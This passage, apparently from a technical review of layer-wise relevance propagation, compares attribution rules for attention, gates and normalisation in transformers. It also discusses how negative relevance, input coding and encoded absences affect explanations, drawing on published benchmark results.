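R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ).

Both denominators also include a small stabiliser.

The equal split between the factors of a product can be derived in two ways. Gradient × input assigns the whole product to each of the N factors, for a total of N times the output, so each share must be divided by N to restore conservation. Shapley values also give an equal split, because if a missing factor counts as zero, the product is zero whichever factor is missing.

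The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by its slope at the actual scores, which gives

R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ · (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)).

Finally, the equal split divides the relevance of each score between the query and the key.

In the example, the weights receive relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. The softmax rule turns the weights' relevance into 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5) = −0.41 for the first score and 0 for the second. The negative sign is correct, because a higher score for the first token would shift weight from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. Of the 2.5 that reaches the softmax, −0.41 passes back to the scores, and the remaining 2.91 stays with a bias term, the part of the softmax that the slope does not account for.

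Achtibat and colleagues consider a bias term appropriate here, because the softmax produces equal weights of 1/N even when all N scores are zero. Earlier LRP methods for transformers avoided this term by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score or by sharing the bias equally among the scores. This is unstable because a score of zero can then receive relevance, which the next step divides by the score. In one example on LLaMA 2-7B, a language model from 2023, this produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and conservative propagation stayed between −4 and 4.

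The same instability may explain why the half rule did poorly in the LSTM. A sigmoid gate is 0.5 when its sum z_g is zero, so the half rule can give relevance to a sum near zero, and LRP-ε then magnifies that relevance. A product does not have this problem if each factor is zero when its own input is zero.

### Normalisation, smooth activations and multiplicative gates

Both methods treat the denominator in normalisation as a constant. Normalisation then only rescales each activation, so under this identity rule the activation receives all the relevance of its normalised value. For example, if the activations are 7 and 1, and the 7 is normalised to 1.4 with a relevance of 1.4, all of that relevance goes to the 7. If the layer also subtracts the mean, that step is linear and LRP-ε handles it. Achtibat and colleagues derive the identity rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, but only after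 adding the bias term back to the single remaining input, which would give the same rule whatever the slope was.

Transformers usually replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes the relevance on unchanged, whereas gradient × input can change its sign and size. At x = −1, for example, GELU outputs −0.16 but its slope is −0.08, so gradient × input gives 0.08 instead of −0.16.

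Many language models also have multiplicative gates in their feed-forward layers, the layers between attention layers that process each token separately. A gate multiplies two quantities computed from the same token, one of them after a smooth activation function. AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each factor, a method known as the half rule.

None of these rules requires writing a separate backward pass. Neural network libraries have a stop-gradient operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. With this operation in the right places, ordinary gradient × input gives the LRP scores. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) lists the necessary changes and uses them to find circuits in language models. Square brackets mark the parts held constant.

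| Operation | Modified computation |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / [√(Var + ε)] |
| GELU | x · [Φ(x)] |
| Attention, conservative propagation | Σᵢ [Aⱼᵢ] · Vᵢ |
| Multiplicative gate, half rule | ½ · u · v + ½ · [u · v] |

The last row works because the second term supplies half of the output but has no derivative. For u = 2 and v = 3, the output is still 6, but each factor now scores 3 instead of 6. AttnLRP does the same for the two products in attention. Its softmax rule needs no change because it is equivalent to using the ordinary gradient of the softmax.

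### The evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by setting tokens or pixels of the input to zero in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a better ranking. They tested a vision transformer (ViT) on 3,200 images and LLaMA 2-7B on two tasks, rating film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, with 4,000 texts for each task.

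They also explained the answers that two other language models, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, gave to questions about a passage. They counted how often the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer. This measure assumes that the model relied on the answer itself, which they accept is not entirely accurate.

| Method | ViT | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
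|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |

For the vision transformer, the treatment of attention hardly mattered. AttnLRP used LRP-γ in the linear layers outside attention, and conservative propagation's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when it did the same. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models if speed is a priority. In language models, they saw no visible noise and used LRP-ε throughout.

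In the language models, much of the improvement came from rules outside attention. On the film reviews, changing only the attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and adding the half rule for multiplicative gates raised it to 2.50. On Wikipedia, the gate rule accounted for nearly half of the improvement. In Mixtral, which sends each token through a few of several subnetworks, accuracy rose from 50% to 70% with the new attention rules, to 78% with the half rule and to 96% with a new rule for the routing. Ali and colleagues had not proposed rules for gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues supplied that part of the baseline themselves by holding one factor constant. The results are good evidence for AttnLRP as a whole, but weaker evidence for sending relevance through the attention softmax.

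### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng and colleagues, objects to equal splitting because the result depends on how the network groups a multiplication. A network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4). In the first case, the equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which each then get 6. In the second case, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

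| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature is removed. Here, setting any factor to zero removes the whole output, so each factor's score equals the whole output. The scores add up to 72, which is more than the output, so no method that conserves relevance could match them. But they do not depend on how the network groups the product.

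Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same explanations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* set out this principle in 2017 and showed that LRP violates it, using two equivalent networks that arrange their ReLUs differently. The z+ rule also violates it when two linear layers are merged. AttnLRP extends the problem to products.

If the network multiplies all three numbers in one step, Achtibat and colleagues' formula for N factors gives a third answer, 8 for each number. Holding all but one factor constant makes the result independent of the grouping, provided the same factor always counts as the signal. But that factor then gets 24 and the other two get nothing, and the choice of signal is a convention.

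You, Zeng and colleagues looked for the effect in a trained network. They built an attention layer without a softmax, so that the product of queries, keys and values could be computed in either order, and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. The two versions, one for each order, shared their weights and gave identical outputs. But their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and almost none with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, gave both versions identical scores. Those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance does not guarantee good scores.

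The softmax between the two products in ordinary attention rules out this particular regrouping but still allows others. In the earlier example, adding 1 to both attention scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the AttnLRP relevances of the scores change from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38. A bias in the keys has this effect because it adds the same amount to every score in a row.

### Leave-one-out in BERT

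You, Zeng and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model that they used to rate sentiment in single sentences from SST and whole film reviews from the IMDB collection. They masked each token in turn, so that no other token could draw on it, and measured the change in the logit. They then correlated these changes with the relevance scores. As a second measure, they used a deletion test like that of Achtibat and colleagues.

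| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short sentences, conservative propagation agreed much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP did slightly better in the deletion test. On the long reviews, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out were practically equal, and conservative propagation did better in the deletion test. So the deletion results for BERT do not show the clear lead that AttnLRP had on LLaMA 2. BERT has no multiplicative gates, which accounted for about half of that lead.

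The last row of the table helps to explain why the two tests can favour different rules. Leave-one-out removes a single token from the full text, whereas a deletion test removes tokens one after another, so its result also depends on how the tokens interact. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either may change the rating little, but removing both may change it a lot. In that case, leave-one-out gives both words low scores. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores did worse in the deletion test than either LRP method, by a wide margin on the long reviews. The correlation with leave-one-out also depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas the deletion test uses only their order.

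A token can also be removed in more than one way. The output in the earlier example is 5, and if the keys and values have no bias, removing a token has the following effects.

| Measure | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative propagation | 3 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.29 | 1 |
| Drop when only the value becomes zero | 3 | 2 |
| Drop when the whole token becomes zero | 1 | 2 |
| Drop when the token is masked | −3 | 1 |

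Conservative propagation matches the first kind of removal exactly, because it also keeps the attention weights fixed. Masking the first token raises the output from 5 to 8, since all the attention weight moves to the second token. AttnLRP also assigns −0.21 to the token whose query produced the scores. Achtibat and colleagues set whole tokens to zero, while You, Zeng and colleagues masked tokens when measuring leave-one-out, so their tests also differ in how they remove tokens.

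You, Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why the softmax rule might cause errors. First, if all the scores are equal, the attention weights are equal by default, but they still receive half of the relevance as if they were evidence. Second, the slope of the softmax describes only small changes, but removing a token can be a large change.

To find where the errors arise, they kept AttnLRP but held the attention weights constant in some layers. On SST, doing this in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than doing it in every layer, while doing it in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this less well, since the correlation reached 0.30 when they changed the first seven layers and fell to 0.20 when they changed only the last two.

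On SST, a mixture of the two methods, with AttnLRP's rules in the first two layers and constant weights in the other ten, beat either method alone on both measures, with a correlation of 0.53 and a deletion score of 0.95. On IMDB, the same mixture was about as good as conservative propagation. As with image networks, the best rule seems to vary with depth, but this evidence comes from one small model.

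### Rules for elementary operations

Each new type of layer has so far needed its own LRP rule, and often a modified copy of the model's code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes instead to define rules for elementary operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. Its method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 such operations. It follows the computation graph, the record of operations that a neural network library keeps to calculate gradients.

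That record lacks some of the values LRP needs. LRP needs the value of each term in a sum to divide relevance between them, but the library does not store these values because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is always 1. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it postpones the division and continues along the graph until it finds a stored value. It recomputes the missing terms from that value, then completes the postponed steps. The total computation grows with the size of the network at the same rate as in an ordinary backward pass.

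Lee and Millan Arias checked DynamicLRP on 15 models for images, text and audio, including Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. The method had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs. This shows that it can run on these models, but not that its scores are right. For addition, for example, they suggest dividing relevance according to the absolute size of each term, which Bach and colleagues gave as an example of a bad rule.

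Lee and Millan Arias tested the relevance scores on four models. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test, where random relevance scores got −0.02. They skipped the softmax in this test, so it compares the two implementations more than their attention rules. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and the Zennit library scored 1.69, but Zennit used less memory and ran faster.

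They also tested two language models that answer questions about a passage. The highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. Only the test on Flan-T5-large used AttnLRP's rules for attention, so good results on this task do not depend on those rules.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem further, to four kinds of operation. It is designed for vision transformers that restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring patches or replace the softmax with something that needs less computation.

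| Operation | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Computing queries, merging patches | LRP-ε or LRP-γ |
| Product of activations | Weights times values | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, LayerNorm | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Dividing an image into windows | Move the relevance with the activation |

If each operation conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them. A new architecture built from these four kinds therefore needs no new derivation.

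Nishankar and colleagues chose to treat attention weights as constant because AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance in their test, compared with 0.82 for conservative propagation. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing relevance to the bias term. On one standard vision transformer, the softmax rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error.

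They then applied both methods to five networks, using 100 images. Where AttnLRP had no rule, they used ordinary gradients. The table gives the sum of the pixel scores as a fraction of the logit, and how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object.

| Network | AttnLRP, sum | AttnLRP, on object | HiLRP, sum | HiLRP, on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
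| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The zeros have the same cause as in the example with activations of 7 and 1. A single normalisation layer without its own rule makes the relevance sum to zero, and the program gives no warning. The maps still looked reasonable and usually had their highest score on the object, so a visual check or a location test would not reveal the fault. HiLRP's software therefore stops if it finds a normalisation layer that it has not modified.

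HiLRP's relevance sums are well below 1. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to LRP-γ in the first layers, and claim exact conservation only for tokens, not for pixels. On EfficientViT-B2, the value of γ affects how much the relevance grows during the backward pass, as well as how the heatmap looks.

As a check that does not depend on location, they estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on two of the networks and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. For Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights a network's last feature maps by their gradients, it was 0.52 and 0.45 on the same two networks and 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. Only the difference on EfficientViT-B2 is clearly larger than the sampling error.

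One network that Nishankar and colleagues tried, MobileViT-v2, does not fit the four kinds. It subtracts an average over the whole image, so every location depends on every other. Holding that average constant made the maps worse at locating objects and did not improve conservation. The researchers have not yet found a rule that works.

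## Negative relevance and missing features

Suppose that a classifier computes a score from three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

y = 5a + 3b − 2c.

An input contains a and c but not b, so y = 3. LRP-0 gives a relevance of 5 to a, 0 to b and −2 to c. Removing c would raise y to 5, which is consistent with c's negative relevance. Adding b would raise y further, to 6, but this can't be inferred from b's relevance of 0. Reading off the negative relevance scores is therefore not enough to find what is holding an output down, because part of the answer may be absent from the input and some negative scores have other causes.

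### What a negative score can mean

In the simplest case, a feature gets a negative score because it is present and lowers the output, as c does. Bach and colleagues explained the score for "6" on a handwritten 2. The lower part of the digit supported "6", but the arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, received strongly negative relevance, and the score for "6" was negative overall. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a bold watermark on an image contributed negatively, which may have led to a wrong classification.

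The present feature can also be something the network stored rather than something in the data. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to a software library for LRP in transformers, traces relevance through a small language model that completes a sentence about cats with the word "dogs". In the later layers, the marker at the start of the text has negative relevance, although the marker itself has no meaning that could count against "dogs". The guide interprets this as a sign that information stored at that position lowers the logit of "dogs", and that the model may be using the position as a scratch pad.

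An absent feature can also receive a negative score if the data represent absence with a negative number.

Finally, a negative score can be an artefact of the rule, for example when large positive and negative relevances nearly cancel. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) examined LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 in *Relative Attributing Propagation*. Suppose a strongly active unit supplies four fifths of the positive contributions to one upper unit, which has a relevance of 1, and four fifths of the negative contributions to another, which has a relevance of 2. It receives 2 · 0.8 · 1 = 1.6 from the first and −1 · 0.8 · 2 = −1.6 from the second, for a total of 0. A slight change in either upper unit's relevance would make the total positive or negative. When Nam and colleagues propagated the positive and negative parts separately for a photograph of a dog, the same parts of the dog scored highly on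 both. In the combined map, most of this relevance cancelled and left positive and negative remainders side by side, so the sign of a single pixel in such a map means little.

LRP-αβ also reverses the sign of every score if it starts from a negative logit. This is a particular risk here because a class whose score someone wants to raise often starts with a low one. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, avoided the reversal by choosing their comparison classes from the 100 with the highest scores, so that the starting value was positive. Using LRP-0 in the output layer also avoids it.

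Dividing the bias among the inputs can also change the sign of a relevance score. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) explains a linear text classifier's output by dividing the bias equally among the different words in the document and adding each share to the word's own contribution. With a bias of −1 and 100 different words, each word's relevance falls by 0.01. A word that added 0.005 to the score then has a relevance of −0.005.

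In Nam and colleagues' own method, negative scores mark the units with the least influence. The method distributes relevance by the absolute size of each contribution, then subtracts the same amount from every active unit so that the total stays the same. Its heatmaps show unimportant background in blue and can show evidence against the class in red. In the example with three features, the method's first step would give c a relevance of +0.86, although c lowered the output.

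### How the coding of absence decides what is visible

LRP-0 missed b because the data represent absence by 0, and a value of 0 contributes nothing. The same function can also be written with −1 for absent and 1 for present:

y = 2.5a′ + 1.5b′ − c′ + 3.

Every input still gets the same output. For the input with a and c but not b, the values are now 1, −1 and 1, and LRP-0 gives 2.5 to a, −1.5 to b, −1 to c and 3 to the bias. The missing b now has a negative score, as does c, which is present. Reversing either feature would raise the output by twice the size of its score, which is 3 for b and 2 for c. One has to look at the values, not the scores, to see that this means inserting b and removing c.

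This works only if the bias keeps its own entry. Sharing it equally would change the scores to 3.5, −0.5 and 0, and c would disappear from the list. Sharing it in proportion to the contributions is impossible, because they add up to zero.

Changing the coding is equivalent to changing the reference value that LRP-0 compares each feature with. In a linear model, a feature with weight w, value x and reference value r gets a score of w(x − r), and the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference. Here are the scores of the same input for four references.

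| Reference | a | b | c | Output at reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features absent (0 and 1 coding) | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Halfway between absent and present (−1 and 1 coding) | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 3 |
| All features present | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Highest possible output (a and b, no c) | 0 | −3 | −2 | 8 |

The last row suits someone who wants to raise the output, because it lists both possible improvements at full size. They add up to −5, which is the output minus its best possible value of 8. This reference is easy to find for a linear model but usually not for a deep network, where the input with the highest output may look nothing like real data.

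Many programs subtract each feature's average from its value, which makes the average the reference. If b occurs in 20% of inputs, its reference is 0.2 and its absence scores 3 · (0 − 0.2) = −0.6. If it occurs in 90% of them, its absence scores −2.7. Adding b would raise the output by 3 in both cases, but its absence gets a score much closer to zero when b is rare.

Negative relevance can therefore reveal a missing feature only relative to a coding or a reference in which absence is not zero.

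In a deep ReLU network, LRP-0 multiplies x − r by the derivative of the output with respect to the feature. Changing the reference changes the first factor but not the derivative, so the negative score of a missing feature is its sensitivity multiplied by its difference from the reference. Sensitivity maps already showed this kind of information, which is why one of them highlighted the empty street in the photograph of a scooter. Recoding brings this information into LRP but has the same weakness, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change and inserting a feature is usually a large one.

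Text offers fewer ways to recode the input. The linear classifier in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* has an input for every word in the vocabulary, set to 0 if the document lacks that word. Absent words contribute nothing and get no share of the bias. The paper also applies layer-wise relevance propagation to a convolutional network whose input consists only of the words in the document, each represented by a vector. An absent word has no place in that input, or in a language model's, so no rule could give it a score. The only way to find out what a missing word would do is to insert it and run the network again.

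### Blank pixels as evidence

The best-known examples of LRP giving relevance to something that isn't there come from early work on handwritten digits. These examples depend on how the pixels were coded. Bach and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that both ink and blank paper could count as evidence.

On an image of a 4, the blank space at the top received strong positive relevance for the class "4". The same space received negative relevance for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. On an image of a 3, the middle horizontal stroke supported both "3" and "8", which share it, while the blank area on the left supported "3" and counted against "8". If white pixels had been encoded as 0, LRP-0 would have given all these blank areas zero relevance.

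In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) explain the score for "9" on an image of another digit. The missing stroke at the upper left, which would have closed the loop, counts against "9" (negative relevance), while the missing stroke at the lower left supports it (positive relevance). They add that a classifier can learn the importance of such a gap only from suitable training data. Without any 3s in that data, it couldn't learn that the empty left side distinguishes a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

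Changing the reference has the same effect as changing the coding. In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to compare an image of a 2 with the most similar image of a 6. The 2 was blank where the 6 had its left-hand arc, and that blank area now counted in favour of "2".

Bach and colleagues also tested whether the negative scores were correct. They multiplied pixels by −1, which swaps black and white and so can either remove ink or add it. They took 1,011 images of a 3, computed each pixel's relevance for the class "8", and reversed the pixels with the most negative relevance first. The score for "3" fell sharply, and after enough changes the network classified the images as 8s. They did the same with 983 images of a 4 and the class "9". The score for "4" again fell sharply, but the score for "9" rose only moderately, and the result looked more like a noisy blob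 on top of a stick than a convincing 9. The pixels with negative scores did separate the two digits, but reversing them all was not enough to turn one into the other.

Nyiri and Gibaru found indirect evidence that negative scores matter for digits. When they kept only the highest-scoring pixels under their Relative LRP rule and blanked the rest, accuracy fell as the share of pixels kept grew from about 20% to 80%. When they ranked the pixels by absolute score instead, the top 5% were enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit. Many of the pixels with negative scores lay close to the digit's outline. Ranking by absolute score finds pixels that matter but doesn't show whether each one counts for or against the digit.

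### Absent features that support an output

The absence of a feature can also raise the output. If the input contains only a, the output of the example is 5, and adding c would lower it to 3. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a feature if inserting the feature into a given input lowers the unit's activation. Inserting a missing feature, by contrast, raises the output. When absent features have the value 0, LRP-0 does not distinguish the two cases. On the input that contains only a, it gives a score of 0 both to b, which would raise the output by 3, and to c, which would lower it by 2.

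The zᴮ rule, designed for pixel values with known limits, does give relevance to encoded absences. With limits of 0 and 1, it divides the relevance in proportion to 5a, 3b and 2(1 − c), so each feature's share grows with its distance from the value that would lower the output most.

| Input | Output | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c present | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a present | 5 | 3.57 | 0 | 1.43 |

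The rule compares the input with the worst possible one, so c receives credit when it is absent. An absent b receives none, because it is already at its least favourable value. Its absence would affect its relevance only if the rule compared the input with a more favourable one.

The signs change if the unit has negative relevance. If the value of 5 belongs to a hidden unit that lowers the final output by 5, the absent c scores −1.43, and inserting it would raise the final output by 2. So zᴮ can reveal a missing feature that would raise the output by suppressing a harmful unit, but not one that would raise it by activating a helpful unit.

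Other rules for the first layer assign relevance to absent features for reasons unrelated to their absence. The flat rule divides the output of 3 equally among the inputs, so b gets +1 even though it is absent and contributed nothing.

### Units that are switched off

Recoding the input doesn't help if the missing feature acts through a hidden unit that is inactive. Consider

y = 2a + 4h, with h = ReLU(a + b − 1.5).

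If a is present and b is absent, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5, so h = 0 and y = 2. Adding b would raise the sum to 0.5 and the output to 4. But h contributes nothing to the output, so it receives no relevance and passes none to b. Even in the coding with −1 and 1, where b makes a negative contribution to the sum inside h, its relevance is zero.

One can get around this by explaining the inactive unit's sum instead of the final output. In the new coding, the sum of −0.5 consists of 0.5 from a, −0.5 from b and −0.5 from the bias, which shows that the absence of b helps keep the unit off. However, it is hard to know which of many thousands of inactive units to examine. A large positive weight to the chosen output is a reason to examine a unit, but it doesn't show that any realistic input would activate it.

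Smooth activation functions give a switched-off unit a small nonzero output, so relevance can still pass through it. If h used GELU, its activation would be −0.15 instead of 0, and b would get a relevance of −0.62 in the new coding. The output approaches 0 as the unit's summed input becomes more negative, so units that are far from switching on still don't show up in the explanation.

Inactive units hide strong suppression as well. Take the unit ReLU(a − wc), with a present.

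| | Activation | LRP-0 score of c |
|---|---|---|
| c absent | 1 | 0 |
| c present, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| c present, w = 2 | 0 | 0 |

LRP-0 shows the effect of an inhibitory feature only if the feature is present and partly suppresses the unit. If the feature switches the unit off completely, it receives zero relevance, even though its effect is larger.

### Contrastive versions of LRP

A natural way to look for evidence against a class is to compare it with competing classes. Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP after finding that ordinary LRP hardly distinguished between classes. They explained three ImageNet networks with the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in all the others. For each image, the maps for the three highest-scoring classes and for a random group of ten were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps highlighted both animals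 whichever class was being explained. Their choice of rules contributed to this, since the z+ rule separates classes poorly when used at the output.

Contrastive LRP computes two maps with the same total relevance and subtracts one from the other:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual).

R is the ordinary map for the chosen class. Gu and colleagues tried two starting points for R_dual. One divides the chosen class's score equally among all the other classes. The other keeps the chosen class but reverses the sign of its last-layer weights, so the z+ rule passes relevance to the hidden units that lowered that class's score.

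Suppose the example has a second class with score y′ = a + 0.5c. For the input with a and c, y = 3 and the z+ rule gives all of it to a. If the rule starts from 3 at the second class instead, it gives 2 to a and 1 to c. Subtracting the second result from the first gives 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. The last step replaces negative values with zero, leaving only the 1 for a.

The map thus no longer shows that c favours the other class. If both maps conserve relevance, their difference sums to zero, so the discarded negative scores are as large in total as the positive ones the method keeps. The map doesn't show that b is missing, whether or not the negative scores are kept.

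Contrastive LRP did separate the zebra from the elephant. Gu and colleagues also took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, replaced a 9 × 9 pixel patch around the highest-scoring point in each with average pixel values, and measured how far the correct class's score dropped. On AlexNet, an early image network, the average drop was 0.16 for LRP, and 0.21 and 0.20 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16 the gain was small, from 0.37 to 0.38 and 0.39, and Guided Backprop did better at 0.45. The test covers only the strongest positive evidence, so it doesn't show what counts against a class.

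*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* objects to penalising all the other classes equally. With 1,000 classes, most of the penalty goes to classes that have nothing to do with the image. The proposed alternative starts from the derivatives of the chosen class's probability with respect to all the logits. These are

pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the chosen class t, and −pₜpₙ for every other class n.

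If the chosen class has a probability of 0.6 and its rivals have 0.3 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. They add up to zero, as in contrastive LRP, but the stronger rival gets three times the penalty of the weaker one. In a picture of a spider's web, this weighting removed almost all of the spider from the map for "spider web". The method did badly when the target filled the whole image, or when it was a minor part of a picture dominated by other objects.

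This method also sets negative scores to zero at the end. Both methods therefore show what favours a class over its rivals. Finding what holds the class back would require keeping the negative scores, and finding missing features would also require a suitable reference.

### Encoded absences in trained networks

Hesse and colleagues asked how often networks rely on the absence of a feature, and how to make this visible. In their basic mechanism, a unit that detects the feature has a negative outgoing weight, and something else, such as another feature or a bias, supplies activation when the feature is absent.

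An ordinary explanation of a class uses images of that class. If the network recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, the snout will rarely appear in photographs of setters and can't receive a score when it is absent. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the "Irish setter" scores on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. A spaniel's snout in those images should get a negative score. In the three-feature example, this corresponds to choosing an input that contains c to find c's −2.

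One demonstration used a small network trained to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. The images also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a unit that responded to red and blue, and a negative connection to a unit that responded to green. The explanation of this output highlighted only the red and blue pixels in images without green, and gave the green pixel a negative score in images that had one.

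Hesse and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference rather than LRP, but the two are equivalent in this network. The network consists of ReLU units without biases, so multiplying the whole input by a positive number leaves the same units active. The gradient is therefore constant from zero to the input, and its average equals the gradient at the input. Integrated Gradients thus gives the same scores as gradient × input, and so does LRP-0. The same argument applies to their other small network, a hand-built motion detector modelled on the fruit fly's visual system.

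The equivalence does not hold with biases or other LRP rules, and this study did not test non-target attribution with a composite. A composite that uses LRP-0 at the output should still show a feature that the last layer weights against the class. If the suppression happens inside a convolutional layer with the z+ rule, the feature will get no relevance for that suppression. LRP-0 will also miss the suppression if the feature switches a hidden unit off completely.

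Hesse and colleagues tested large networks without using relevance scores. For each unit or channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places) in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 ImageNet images that activated it most, pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The patches were either random or among those that activated the channel most or least. The table gives the mean activations.

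| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

A patch of this size covers less than 5% of a standard 224 × 224 image. In VGG19, a random patch lowered the mean activation by 10% and a least-activating patch lowered it by 68%, so covering up part of the image explains little of the drop. The suppression was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of the vision transformer's 768 units, so encoded absences are evidently common. Hesse and colleagues also show, in examples selected by hand, which patches suppress three ResNet-50 channels. These patches often come from related classes. For example, a channel that supports "Border collie" responds less when the image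 contains features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog.

The effect on the network's decisions is harder to establish. Pasting eight least-activating patches for a channel important to the prediction along the border of correctly classified images changed the predicted class in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog is also positive evidence for that breed. When the patches could only lower activations, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression alone can therefore change a decision, but it accounts for a small part of the 84%.

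Negative scores by themselves are weak evidence that a network encodes the absence of a feature. On ResNet-50, the amount of negative attribution averaged 178 on images chosen because they contained suppressing patches and 112 on random images. Hesse and colleagues attribute the high figure for random images to noise and to suppressing features that happen to be in them.

Their most practical result concerns a bias in photographs of skin lesions. In a well-known collection, many of the benign lesions appear next to colourful patches. The researchers exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. A standard remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch gets any relevance for the correct class, here "benign". They added a second penalty for the patch's relevance to "malignant". The table shows accuracy on new images, averaged over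 five training runs.

| Penalty | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

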